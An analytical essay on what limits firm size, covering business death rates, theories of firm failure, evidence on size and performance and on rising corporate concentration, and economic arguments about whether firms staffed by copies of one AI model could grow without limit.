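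Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1 per cent of the deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5 per cent and liquidation for 3.5 per cent. Another 15.2 per cent of the companies had become unlisted, and 28.0 per cent had disappeared for some other reason. Most of the rest had gone private.

Mergers and bankruptcies have opposite effects on firm size. If a company with 10,000 employees buys one with 5,000, the database records a death, but the buyer now has 15,000 employees. If every death were a merger and no new firms opened, there would be fewer and larger firms each year until one firm owned everything. After a bankruptcy, the staff and machines usually end up spread among many different firms.

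If only bankruptcies and liquidations count as failures, the hazard rate is about 0.55 per cent a year and the half-life is 125 years. If failures also include the unlisted companies and those with other causes of death, the rate rises to about 3.5 per cent and the half-life falls to about 20 years. The true rate is probably in between, although some mergers hide a failure, because owners may sell a company because it is about to collapse.

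Daepp and colleagues suggest that mergers are roughly neutral on average. Following Coase and Williamson, they reason that if two firms have already settled on the cheapest split between what they make and what they buy, joining them should bring little gain or loss. They found that a firm's risk of being bought, like its risk of dying in other ways, hardly changes with age, which they take as consistent with their suggestion. But they did not measure what any merger gained or lost.

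### Why new businesses die faster

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes survival rates for new private businesses. The latest national figures used here run to March 2025 and come from *22.1% of New US Businesses Close Within a Year*, an analysis of the Bureau's data by the loan marketplace LendingTree. They compare three groups of businesses that opened at different times. The Bureau also followed a single group from 2013 to 2023.

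| | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New businesses, figures to March 2025 | 77.9% | 51.4% | 34.7% |
| Businesses that opened in the year to March 2013 | 79.6% | 50.6% | 34.7% |
| A constant hazard rate with a ten-year half-life | 93% | 71% | 50% |

Survival may have worsened since then. In Florida, 45.2 per cent of the businesses established by March 2021 were still active five years later, down from 49.5 per cent for the previous year's group, according to WFTV's *Florida private-sector business survival rate falls to 45.2%* (2026).

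In the 2013 group, 20 per cent of the businesses died in their first year and 13 per cent of the survivors died in their second. From the sixth year to the tenth, the annual death rate averaged about 7 per cent, the same as for listed companies. The rate seems to keep falling after that. According to Sherwood News (2025), about a third of businesses survive ten years, one in five survive twenty and 13 per cent thirty. These figures imply an annual death rate of about 5 per cent in the second decade and 4 per cent in the third.

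The hazard rate can fall as businesses age even if none of them gets safer, because the weak ones tend to fail first. Suppose half of all new businesses are weak, with a 30 per cent chance of failing each year, and half are strong, with a 5 per cent chance. In the first year, 17.5 per cent of them fail. After ten years, nearly all the weak ones are gone, and the rate among the survivors is about 6 per cent.

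Listed companies have mostly been through this already. A business likely to fail in its second year seldom sells shares to the public, so the weakest never enter the database. Those that do list have just raised money, which can carry them through some bad years. Daepp and colleagues found fewer deaths in the first few years after listing than a constant rate would produce. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler had found a similar period of protection just after founding in an earlier study of West German businesses.

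The two sets of figures also measure different things. The government counts establishments, which are usually single places of work, so a chain's new branch counts as a birth (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions*). A shop that a bigger chain buys and keeps open normally counts as surviving, whereas the other database counts a listed company as dead when somebody buys it. The two rates of 7 per cent therefore agree partly by coincidence.

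The ages of American establishments also suggest that the hazard rate falls with age. If the same number opened every year and 7 per cent of all establishments closed each year, about 7 per cent would be less than a year old and 11 per cent would be more than 32. The actual national shares in March 2025 were both higher, at 11 per cent and 14 per cent (Grimoldby 2026, *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments*).

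### How death limits size

Steady growth and a constant hazard rate produce a Pareto distribution of firm sizes. This holds if the same number of firms open every year, and if every firm starts at size 1, grows at rate g until it dies, and faces the same hazard rate d, independently of the others. The independence assumption might fail for copies of one AI model.

1. A firm of age a has size s = e^(g·a), so it reaches size s at age a = (ln s)/g.
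2. The share of living firms that are older than a is e^(−d·a).
3. The firms larger than s are the ones older than (ln s)/g, so their share is e^(−d·(ln s)/g).

This simplifies to:

share of firms larger than s = s^(−d/g)

With a death rate of 6.9 per cent and a growth rate of 6.5 per cent, the power d/g is about 1.06, which is what Axtell found for American firms. The growth rate is an assumption chosen to match his figure. The table shows how much the number of giant firms changes if either rate is slightly different.

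| Death rate | Growth rate | Power | Firms over 1,000 times the starting size, per million | Firms over 100,000 times, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 6.5% | 1.52 | 27 | 0.02 |
| 6.9% | 5.0% | 1.38 | 72 | 0.13 |
| 6.9% | 6.5% | 1.06 | 650 | 5 |
| 6.9% | 7.5% | 0.92 | 1,700 | 25 |
| 5.8% | 6.5% | 0.89 | 2,100 | 35 |

The highest and lowest death rates in the table are both estimates by Daepp and colleagues for the same companies. With a growth rate of 6.5 per cent, the highest makes giants extremely rare and the lowest makes them common. A drop in the death rate from 7.6 to 6.4 per cent would be enough to produce the fall in the power that Cao and co-authors estimated for the largest American firms.

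The average size of a firm in this model is d/(d − g) times its starting size, or about 17 times in the middle row. If the growth rate equals or exceeds the death rate, the average has no finite value. The oldest firms would then have a larger share of all employees each year, so death would no longer limit their share of the economy.

In an economy with a fixed number of workers, growth couldn't stay that fast. When firms die, new firms hire few of their workers because new firms start small. Existing firms hire the rest, so their combined growth rate can be only slightly below the death rate. This alone pushes the power to just above one. If the death rate fell to 5 per cent and the number of firms stayed the same, there would be fewer workers to hire, growth would slow to about 4.7 per cent, and the power would still be 1.06. A lower death rate therefore makes giant firms more common only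 if growth doesn't slow too.

The model also assumes that large firms are as likely to die as small ones, which is doubtful. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) reports that 310,000 establishments died in the second quarter of 2025, with a loss of 923,000 jobs, about three each. At that pace about 13 per cent of establishments die in a year, but they account for less than 3 per cent of jobs. Some had shrunk before they closed, so the figures understate how large they once were. Even so, a death rate of 3 per cent among large firms couldn't balance growth of 6.5 per cent, so something else would have to slow their growth.

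There is some evidence that growth slows. The Santa Fe Institute notes that in a chart of some 30,000 listed companies, sales adjusted for inflation and the growth of the economy rise steeply at first, then tend to level off as the companies mature. If most companies stop gaining on the economy long before they die, death doesn't determine their size.

Steady growth can't explain the largest firms either. A firm that began with one employee and grew by 6.5 per cent a year would need about 224 years to reach Walmart's size, but Walmart opened its first store in 1962. The largest firms must have grown much faster than the average for part of their lives, as models of random growth allow.

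### Why firms fail

The economist Boyan Jovanovic proposed in 1982 that founders learn how efficient their firm is only by running it. Suppose half of all new cafés are good and earn an average of $60,000 a year, while the other half are bad and earn an average of $20,000. The owner of a new café could earn $40,000 in another job. Each café's earnings vary from year to year on a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation of $40,000, so one year's profit is weak evidence of which kind it is. If she earns $20,000 in her first year, the chance that her café is good falls from 50 to 38 per cent. After a second such year the chance is 27 per cent, and she can expect only about $31,000 a year if she stays open. Because the other job pays more, she eventually closes if such years continue.

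But if her café has averaged $60,000 a year for ten years, the chance that it is good is 99.3 per cent, and a year at $20,000 lowers that only to 98.9 per cent. In Jovanovic's model, surviving firms have little left to learn, so old firms should hardly ever fail.

In a 1992 model by the economist Hugo Hopenhayn, a firm's efficiency keeps changing. A café that has done well for ten years may lose its cook, or a new road may take away its customers. Each firm must pay some costs however little it sells, and it closes when its efficiency falls too low to make staying open worthwhile. New firms keep opening in the hope of doing better, so firms come and go even if the industry as a whole never changes. New firms are more likely to fail than old ones if they start closer to the point of closing, but an old firm at the same level of efficiency is just as likely to fail.

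The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1977 and 1984 that most organisations can't change as fast as their surroundings. Customers and lenders prefer an organisation that does the same thing reliably, but the fixed routines that make it reliable also make it hard to change. When cameras no longer needed film, a company organised around making film had the wrong factories, staff and habits. Hannan and Freeman thought trying to change could increase the risk of failure, because an organisation that gives up its routines is temporarily as vulnerable as a new one.

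Jovanovic's learning model predicts that the hazard rate falls with age, as does Hopenhayn's model if new firms start out weak. The fall alone therefore cannot show which explanation is right, but comparing firms of the same size and different ages can. In Hopenhayn's model, a firm's current efficiency determines both its size and its risk of failure, so age should make no further difference. Jovanovic's model predicts that age still matters, because the owner of an older firm has more years of results to judge by. Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson followed more than 200,000 new American manufacturing plants in a 1989 study and found that failure became rarer with both size and age. This favours learning, although the number of employees is only a rough measure of efficiency.

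Ariel Pakes and Richard Ericson tried another test in 1998. If a firm's efficiency never changes, its early results remain evidence of that efficiency, so its initial size should help predict its size many years later, even after accounting for its recent size. If efficiency keeps changing, initial size should gradually stop being useful for prediction. In data from Wisconsin, shops fitted the learning model, in which efficiency is fixed, while manufacturers fitted a model in which it keeps changing. The main reason for failure may therefore differ between industries.

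Learning alone also does not easily explain why about 4 per cent of businesses in their third decade still close each year. By then the owners should know how good their businesses are, so either the businesses or their surroundings must have changed.

Hannan and Freeman's theory is harder to test with death rates. If firms steadily fell behind, one might expect their death rate to rise with age, but Daepp and colleagues found that it didn't. However, a firm that can't adapt may survive for decades until its market changes, and then someone may buy it before it goes bankrupt. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett found more direct evidence in a 1993 study of about a thousand Finnish newspapers. A newspaper was more likely to fail after a major change, and this extra risk faded with time. Newspapers already in trouble may be more likely to make major changes, though, so the changes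 may not have caused all of the failures.

Large size does not cause failure in any of these theories. In the models of Jovanovic and Hopenhayn, a large firm is one that has done well, so it is less likely to fail than a small one. Hannan and Freeman expected large organisations to change more slowly, but also to have more resources to survive an attempt to change. Daepp and colleagues found that companies that were larger when they first appeared in the database tended to last longer.

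## Whether large size lowers performance, or demand, rivals and law stop growth

Large firms last longer than small ones, which counts against theories in which management gets worse with size. Many economists think mostly external limits stop a large firm from growing. Its customers want only so much, rivals take some of those customers, and workers and loans become more expensive as the firm needs more of them. If it tries to buy its rivals, competition law may block the purchase. On this view, managers may run a firm as well at 500,000 employees as at 5,000.

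### How a firm can stop growing without getting worse

Suppose a company can make any number of kettles for $20 each. At $80 nobody buys one, and each dollar off the price sells another 10,000 a year.

| Price | Kettles sold per year | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 200,000 | $12 million | $4 million | $8 million |
| $50 | 300,000 | $15 million | $6 million | $9 million |
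| $40 | 400,000 | $16 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| $30 | 500,000 | $15 million | $10 million | $5 million |

The company should make only 300,000 kettles. To sell another 100,000, it would have to cut the price by $10 for everyone, including the 300,000 customers who would have paid $50. Its revenue would rise by only $1 million, and the extra kettles would cost $2 million to make. Its managers could run a factory twice as large just as well, but expanding would reduce the company's profit.

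A rival makes the company smaller still. If a second firm has the same costs, and each firm chooses its most profitable output given the other's, each makes 200,000 kettles. The price falls to $40 and each earns $4 million. If the two merged, they would cut total output from 400,000 to 300,000, raise the price to $50 and increase their joint profit from $8 million to $9 million. This gain is the incentive to expand that worried Knight. Competition law is meant to block such mergers, so here the law limits the firm's size.

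Rising wages can have the same effect as falling prices. If a firm employs 1,000 people at $50,000 and has to offer $52,000 to attract another 100, it has to raise the pay of the first 1,000 as well. Counting those raises, each new worker costs the firm $72,000.

Large firms pay 10 to 15 per cent more than small firms after adjusting for skills and trade unions, according to a 1990 study by Brown, Hamilton and Medoff cited in *Do Diseconomies of Scale Impact Firm Size and Performance* (Canbäck, Samouel and Price, 2006). This may be because a large firm has to recruit from farther away, which would be a limit from outside the firm. But another study cited in the paper found that workers in large workplaces were 30 per cent less satisfied, so the higher pay may instead compensate for duller jobs, which would make it a cost of size itself.

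Coase's point about new products is a problem for the view that only demand, rivals and competition law limit a firm's size. These limit how much a firm sells in one market much more than how many markets it enters, so a company that has run out of kettle buyers can make toasters. A defender of the view can reply that other companies already make toasters, and a kettle maker has no particular advantage over them. But on that view owning both businesses should do no harm either, so some firms would end up in hundreds of industries by luck.

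The evidence suggests that large size lowers performance somewhat. Canbäck and colleagues describe two studies of Fortune 500 companies in which Richard Rumelt found that focused firms earned three to four percentage points more on their capital than highly diversified ones. But a company in a declining industry has a good reason to diversify, so poor profits may cause diversification as well as result from it.

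Production costs also seem to give outside forces wide scope to determine firm size. Joe Bain studied twenty manufacturing industries and found large savings from bigger plants in only two, cars and typewriters. Companies with several plants usually had unit costs only 1 or 2 per cent lower than a company with one plant of efficient size. F. M. Scherer and David Ross later found that the largest firms in twelve industries were two to ten times larger than economies of scale required. If unit costs hardly change over such a wide range, demand and luck can determine how large a firm becomes within it. But these findings don't rule out a sharp rise in costs at some larger size.

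### A test on 784 American manufacturers

Canbäck and colleagues tried to measure the four management problems that Williamson expected to get worse with size, which are listed in the first four rows of the table below. They studied 784 American manufacturers with sales of more than $500 million in 1998. No company reports any of these problems, so the researchers used indirect measures.

The table gives the results of the final model. Each number is the change in growth or profit, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the factor on the left, if the other factors stay the same. Growth is the average for 1993 to 1998, and profit is the return on shareholders' money minus the cost of that money. A dash means the final model left out that link.

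| Factor | How they measured it | Growth | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low commitment | Labour cost per employee | −0.13 | – |
| Managers out of touch | Senior managers' years with the firm, and the firm's age | −0.51 | −0.70 |
| Weak rewards for merit | Research spending as a share of sales | – | −0.39 |
| Distorted messages | Number of levels in the hierarchy | – | −0.18 |
| Economies of scale | Fixed costs, in total and relative to sales | – | +0.46 |
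| Specialised assets | Low foreign sales, few products, little vertical integration | +0.32 | +0.52 |
| Organisation | Ratings of corporate governance, and separate divisions | +0.36 | +0.79 |

The strongest result is that firms with long-serving managers and a long history grew more slowly. The effect of distorted messages, the problem closest to Williamson's control loss, was too weak to distinguish from chance. The effect of out-of-touch managers on profit shrinks from −0.70 to about −0.23 after including the model's separate positive link from a firm's age to its profit.

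The last two rows describe ways to reduce the harm done by size. Williamson thought large firms do better if they form separate divisions, so that senior executives can leave daily decisions to others. One study of oil companies from 1955 to 1968 found that forming divisions raised the return on shareholders' money by about two percentage points. In the model, a firm one standard deviation better than average on both specialised assets and organisation would grow 0.68 standard deviations faster. This would roughly offset the 0.64 it would lose by being one standard deviation worse than average on both commitment and how well managers stay in touch. For profit, the gains exceed the losses.

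Canbäck and colleagues also estimated how strongly a firm's number of employees is associated with each problem and with economies of scale. Multiplying these estimates by the ones in the table gives a rough estimate of the overall effect of size. A firm one standard deviation larger than another would grow about 0.3 standard deviations more slowly, but its profit would be almost the same. Canbäck and colleagues suggest that this supports Penrose, since size seems to affect growth more than profit. But the result fits her theory only loosely, because her limit is no tighter for large firms than for small ones.

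### What the comparison cannot show

The measures could easily produce these results even if size did no harm. A company that has doubled in five years has probably hired or promoted many new executives, so fast growth would shorten the average tenure of its senior managers. Old companies are also more common in old industries, where demand has stopped growing. The model leaves out a firm's industry, customers and rivals, and Canbäck and colleagues recommend that later research look closely at industry effects.

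Some of the other measures are doubtful too. Research spending reduces this year's profit even if every researcher is well rewarded, because accountants usually record it as an expense. A firm scores worse on the measure of specialised assets if it is vertically integrated, but Williamson expected firms to integrate where assets are specialised. The ratings of corporate governance came partly from business magazines, which may rate a company highly because it is profitable.

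*Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (Canbäck, 2004) also lacked some data for most of its 784 firms. It had labour costs for only 146, senior managers' tenure for 163 and governance ratings for 229.

Even with perfect measures, comparing different firms in one year doesn't show what would happen to a firm if it grew. Suppose a company with excellent managers stops at 200,000 employees and one with ordinary managers stops at 20,000, each because further growth would reduce its profit. The two might well be equally profitable, and a researcher who compared them would conclude that size makes no difference, even though either would have earned less profit if it had doubled in size.

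### Sons and brothers in Indian textile firms

An experiment avoids some of these problems. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter*, gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that didn't get it. The plants that adopted the consultants' practices raised their productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. Quality and efficiency improved, and the plants kept less stock. Within three years, the firms had opened more plants.

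Bloom and colleagues concluded that limits on managers' time had kept the best-managed firms from using their advantage to take customers from the others. Members of the owning family held every senior position in all the firms studied, and the number of male family members was closely tied to the firm's size. The owner of one of the best-managed firms said he couldn't expand because he had "no sons, no brothers", according to a policy brief on the research from the International Growth Centre (IGC, 2011).

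Suppose a mill earns $100,000 a year with a relative in charge, but only $25,000 before the manager's pay under an outsider, who is less careful or steals yarn. If the outsider is paid $30,000, hiring him loses money. A family with three men available to manage will therefore run only three mills, however good its methods are. If a mill earned $60,000 under an outsider, the family would gain $30,000 a year by opening a fourth and could keep adding more. Akcigit, Alp and Peters (2020) built a similar model of growth, in which owners have a fixed amount of time and expand only if they can delegate. They fitted it to data on American and Indian plants and to the results of the textile experiment.

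This is the clearest evidence in the section for a limit inside the firm, and the limit is mainly an agency cost. But conditions outside the firm determine how severe it is. Akcigit and colleagues mention in a separate account of their research that outside managers in poor countries may be less productive because they have less education or because of problems within firms. Rivals were also weaker than they might have been. According to the IGC's brief, lack of finance kept most new firms from entering, and heavy tariffs kept out imports.

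The link between male relatives and firm size doesn't prove that the supply of relatives limited growth, since a large firm may attract relatives who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Owners may have opened new plants because better records let them supervise more mills in the same time, but higher profits may also have given them the money to build. The consultants may also have loosened a limit on demand, since better cloth is easier to sell.

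### A century of rising concentration

The history of large American companies is hard to reconcile with a fixed maximum size. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 to measure the largest corporations' share of the economy. The top 1 per cent of corporations held 70 per cent of corporate assets in 1931 and 97 per cent in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60 per cent in 1959 to 80 per cent in 2018.

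The increase came at different times in different industries, as these averages show.

| Share of assets owned by the top 1 per cent of corporations | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Mining | 54% | 59% | 78% | 89% | 93% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |
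| Agriculture | 33% | 36% | 31% | 41% | 47% |

These figures could mislead because the top 1 per cent grew from about 4,600 companies in 1930 to 58,000 in 2010, as the total number of corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. The share held by the top 1 per cent could have risen simply because many people had set up tiny companies. Kwon and colleagues therefore also measured the share of a fixed number of companies, such as the largest 5,000, and found a similar rise.

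Kwon and colleagues report that the 100 largest manufacturers' share of manufacturing assets rose from around 20 per cent in 1909 to more than 50 per cent by the 1970s. This weakens one argument that large size has disadvantages, which Canbäck based on the steady share of the 117 largest industrial firms since 1931. The two findings don't quite contradict each other, because they cover different periods and groups of firms. Kwon and colleagues also note that studies of only a few giants tend to find weaker trends.

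Employment has concentrated much less than assets have. The top 1 per cent of firms, ranked by number of employees, had 55 per cent of all employees in 1979 and about 60 per cent in the 2010s. In 2020 David Autor and his co-authors found a similar pattern, which they called "scale without mass", in detailed census data for many industries. The top firms produce more with fewer workers. This is roughly what one would expect if people are harder to direct than machines, but it could also mean that large firms automate more than small ones, or buy more of their cleaning, transport and security from other companies.

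If there is a limit on how many people a firm can employ, it has risen as well. When Canbäck studied the 784 firms, no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy. By 2026 Walmart had more than two million employees, although total American employment had grown far less proportionally.

### Why large firms gained

Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma, in a post about their article, suggest that technology may have made large organisations easier to run by reducing what economists call the knowledge problem. People at the centre can't easily find out what people elsewhere know, such as which shop is about to run out of umbrellas. Computers and telephones help with this. But if this were the main explanation, large firms would probably have gained employees about as fast as assets.

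Fixed costs explain that difference better. Suppose a retailer can pay $10 million a year for software that saves a dollar on every order. A company with 50 million orders would gain $40 million a year, while one with a million orders would lose $9 million and so wouldn't buy it. The larger company can then cut its prices and take customers from the smaller one, and it needs hardly any more programmers to serve them. The 2021 draft of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* reports that concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and at about the time they invested. But those industries may have invested because they already had large firms that could afford to, so this pattern doesn't show whether the investment or the concentration came first.

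Weak enforcement of American competition law can't explain the whole rise in concentration. Critics say that since about 1980 it has let large firms buy rivals and keep out new ones, but concentration in manufacturing rose most before the 1970s, when the authorities were stricter about mergers. If large firms had gained mainly by escaping competition, we would also expect their profits to have risen. Kwon and colleagues found no long-term trend in profit per dollar of sales, though it has increased slightly since the 1980s. The largest corporations were more profitable than the rest, but the gap didn't noticeably change.

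None of this shows that competition policy was adequate in recent decades. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and point out that markups, the difference between prices and costs, measure it better than concentration does. National concentration can also rise while local competition increases. If a supermarket chain opens a branch in a town with one independent grocer, its share of national sales rises, but shoppers in the town now have two shops instead of one.

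Fixed costs seem to me the best supported of the three for the century as a whole, and easier management may well have helped.

 

### Telling the two kinds of limit apart

A sudden rise in demand would help to show whether the limits on a firm's growth lie inside or outside it. Suppose another country drops its tariff on kettles and a kettle maker's orders double. If the firm had stopped growing only for lack of customers, it would make twice as many kettles at the same cost of $20 each. If its managers were already fully stretched, its costs would rise, or it would turn orders away and other firms would take them. Lucas's observation that existing firms meet most changes in demand suggests that ordinary firms have room to grow. But most such changes are small, and a firm that can easily grow by 10 per cent may still be unable to grow tenfold.

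The opposite test would add managers and leave demand alone. Researchers could pay for experienced managers at randomly chosen firms and check whether those firms then made more of the same product at the same price. A firm with too few customers would have no reason to expand, however many managers it had. The Indian experiment came close to this, but it also improved the cloth. A cleaner version would measure how many hours owners spent supervising each mill before and after. It would also offer loans to some of the firms that weren't given managers, to find out whether firms had lacked managers or money.

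## Whether copied AI agents could run a firm of any size

Firms that tried to grow by hiring more managers would soon run out of good ones. AI managers would not be scarce in this way, because an owner could run as many copies of one trained model as there were computers for. Several writers have concluded that a firm of such copies could grow far larger than any human firm, perhaps without limit.

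Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He wrote that bureaucracy and agency problems offset the savings from size in human organisations. An AI system could avoid much of this loss, he argued, because its parts need not have preferences of their own. It would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach.

The cryptographer Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, went further. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Wei Dai argued that a company would lose nearly all its internal coordination costs if all its workers were AGIs that did what its chief executive wanted. Employees hide information, and employers pay to check on them, because the two want different things. On efficiency grounds alone, Wei Dai saw no reason why copies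 of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

Part of the gain would come from merging monopolies in different industries. The kettle company described earlier spent $20 on each kettle, charged $50 and earned $9 million a year from 300,000 kettles. If $8 of that $20 is the cost of making the heating element, and a separate monopoly makes the elements, that monopoly's most profitable price for them is $38. The kettle company then charges $65 and sells only 150,000 kettles, and the two companies together earn $6.75 million. A merger would raise profits and lower the price, but in a human firm the managers of the element division might still hold out for $38 because it makes their results look better. Managers who all wanted the same thing would charge $8 for the elements.

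The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) applied the idea to management in *What fully automated firms will look like*. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, can't personally oversee its roughly 200,000 employees, but an AI version of him could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of itself. Only the number of chips would limit how much it could attend to. A central copy could also learn from everything the others saw. Patel gave himself a 25 per cent chance of being roughly right about how such firms would work.

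### What the copies would still have to tell one another

An agent that shares its employer's aims has no reason to hide what it knows, but it still has to pass that knowledge on. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. He wrote that in the large companies where he had worked, the trouble was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily, not that he wanted something different. Explaining the plan to everyone could take a lot of work even if they all wanted it to succeed.

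Patel expects copies to exchange their internal states directly, with almost no misunderstanding. But a copy needs computing time to take in what the others send. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) reports that AI models could by then consider a few hundred to about 2,000 pages at once. If each of 30,000 copied managers wrote one page a day, the copy at the top couldn't consider all the pages at once. It would need fifteen others to read 2,000 pages each and condense them, and some detail would get lost.

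This would again be a hierarchy, but a very flat one. If each copy could direct 2,000 others, two steps down from the top would reach 4 million agents. If 90 per cent of the top agent's intention survived each step, 81 per cent would reach the bottom. A human firm with five subordinates to each manager would need about ten steps to reach as many people, and only 35 per cent would survive. Reading one page about an agent is much less work than directing it, so the real span of control would be smaller than 2,000. Even so, copying would let a firm grow much larger before it reached Williamson's limit, though the limit would still exist.

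Wei Dai also replied to Shah that if sharing information across the whole firm takes too many resources, headquarters can run each division as a separate company and look for the rare cases where coordination is worthwhile. Wei Dai took this idea from the economist Robin Hanson, and Williamson called this policy selective intervention. Williamson objected that headquarters can't bind itself to the policy and that managers neglect machines they don't own, but both problems arise from differing aims. Without such differences, a merged firm should never do worse than the separate firms.

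Shah partly conceded, saying he was now more convinced that conflicts of interest harm firms much more than other coordination problems do. Wei Dai also still had some doubts, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values may coordinate poorly, and Wei Dai never found out what other causes of poor coordination Hanson had in mind. Wei Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a warning against predicting the future from theory.

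### When headquarters should own everything

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the most famous argument against central planning in 1945. He thought that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, short-lived or hard to put into words, so nobody can collect it in one place. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig modeled how this conclusion changes if AI can record local knowledge and process far more of it.

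The argument starts from Grossman and Hart's point that ownership affects what people are willing to invest beforehand. One example is a café chain with a headquarters and local managers. A manager can work to learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the café, she benefits from that work even if she falls out with headquarters, because she can carry on alone. She has less reason to learn if headquarters owns the café, since she would lose it in a dispute.

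As long as only a café's manager knows her neighbourhood's tastes, headquarters gains nothing by owning the café, because it can't run it properly without her. The managers should then own their cafés, as Hayek would have expected. But if an AI system can learn those tastes from the sales records, headquarters could own both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and it could plan all the cafés together.

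Whether that is worthwhile depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, L, is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs her café together with others. Local autonomy, A, is the share of her effort's value that she could get without headquarters.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party the average of what it would add if the parties joined one by one in random order. With two cafés, a manager joins before headquarters in half of the possible orders, and then adds only what she can do alone. In a sixth of them she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining third she joins last, and then it makes no difference who owns what. Leaving that third out, her reward for effort that would add one dollar to her own café under headquarters is:

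- L/6 if headquarters owns both cafés
- 1/6 + A/2 if each manager owns her own

Headquarters should therefore own the cafés if L/6 is greater than 1/6 + A/2, which simplifies to L > 1 + 3A. If a manager could get half the value alone (A = 1/2), coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to justify this.

A chain with N cafés may have a headquarters that can deal with only K of them at a time. If the cafés are alike, one owner is better when:

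L > (N/K) · (1 + A·(N + 1)/(N − 1))

The middle column of the table gives this threshold for 100 cafés and an A of 0.5.

| Cafés headquarters can deal with | Coordination gain needed | Gain needed if neglected cafés run as before |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 75 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Better information processing makes central ownership easier to justify, but the formula probably overstates the effect. It treats the joint work of headquarters and a neglected café as worthless unless the whole chain takes part. A sensible headquarters would let such a café carry on as before. The threshold would then be 1 + (N/K)·A·(N + 1)/(N − 1), which gives the values in the last column. With this threshold, doubling K from 50 to 100 lowers the threshold by a quarter instead of by half.

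With a coordination gain of 3 and the original formula, a headquarters that can deal with 50 cafés is sure to be the better owner of up to 99, and one that can deal with 500 is sure to be the better owner of up to 999. A larger chain might still gain from having one owner, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the number of cafés headquarters can deal with (K) always keeps up with the number in the chain (N), the threshold falls towards 1 + A as the chain grows, and the model then contains no limit on size.

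Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to retailers that centralised their decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. These cases show that better information can move decisions to the centre of a firm, but not that the firm could then grow without limit. Both companies kept buying from independent suppliers.

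### Knowledge that stays local

Some knowledge may never reach headquarters, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge. People still read faces and handle unfamiliar objects better than machines do in many situations. AI models also learn less from rare cases, whereas a radiologist may recognise a disease that hardly appears in the records. The café chain's central system can learn from sales how many people bought soup, but not why someone walked out without ordering.

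Signals also take time to travel. Share-trading programs run close to the exchange because a distant program would react too late, and a rover on Mars has to make many decisions itself because a signal from Earth takes minutes to arrive. This delay is a reason to let a local agent decide, but a weak reason to have a separate firm. NASA owns its rovers, and an owner who can trust distant copies of one AI can let each act alone.

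The stronger reason for separate owners is that no plan can cover everything, even if machines write it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest that local AI agents may need the right to decide what to do in situations nobody foresaw, but they expect such situations to become a smaller share of the economy as AI improves. They also suggest that local decisions may work better in turbulent periods, which fits Kaldor's view that a firm needs coordination mainly because things change.

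### Why better workers need not mean larger firms

Greater ability alone might leave firms the size they are. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence, meaning how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, meaning how well agents work together. In the simplest version of their model, a firm with m agents produces:

output per agent = q · e^(φm/(1 + m)) · (1 + m)^(c − 1)

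Here q is competence and c is coordination. The term with φ is the gain from dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last term is the net loss from working with more colleagues. If c is below one, this last term shrinks as the firm grows.

To find the best size, take logarithms and set the effect of one more agent to zero:

φ/(1 + m)² = (1 − c)/(1 + m), so m = φ/(1 − c) − 1

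The best size does not depend on the agents' competence, q, because doubling q doubles what every agent produces in a firm of any size. In Lucas's model, a more talented manager runs a larger firm, but talented managers are scarce in that model. If anyone can copy the best agent, a second firm can be as good as the first, and neither has to grow beyond its best size.

The table uses their value for φ, 1.75, and a competence of 1.

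| Coordination | Best number of agents | Output per agent at that size | Loss per agent if the firm is ten times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.58 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.41 | 1.4% |
| 0.999 | 1,749 | 5.71 | 0.14% |

The best size is as sensitive to c as it was in Williamson's model to the share of the intention that survives each level. But judging by the last column, knowing the best size exactly would hardly matter, because a firm with nearly perfect coordination can be ten times larger than that and lose almost nothing. Demand, rivals or luck would then determine its size long before c reached one.

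If c is above one, output per agent keeps rising as the firm grows. In a large enough market, one firm made up only of AI agents eventually produces nearly everything. In a small market, it runs out of customers before reaching that point, and human firms can survive. If coordination improves further, the giant firm's share of output may rise while its number of agents falls, because each agent produces more and demand is limited.

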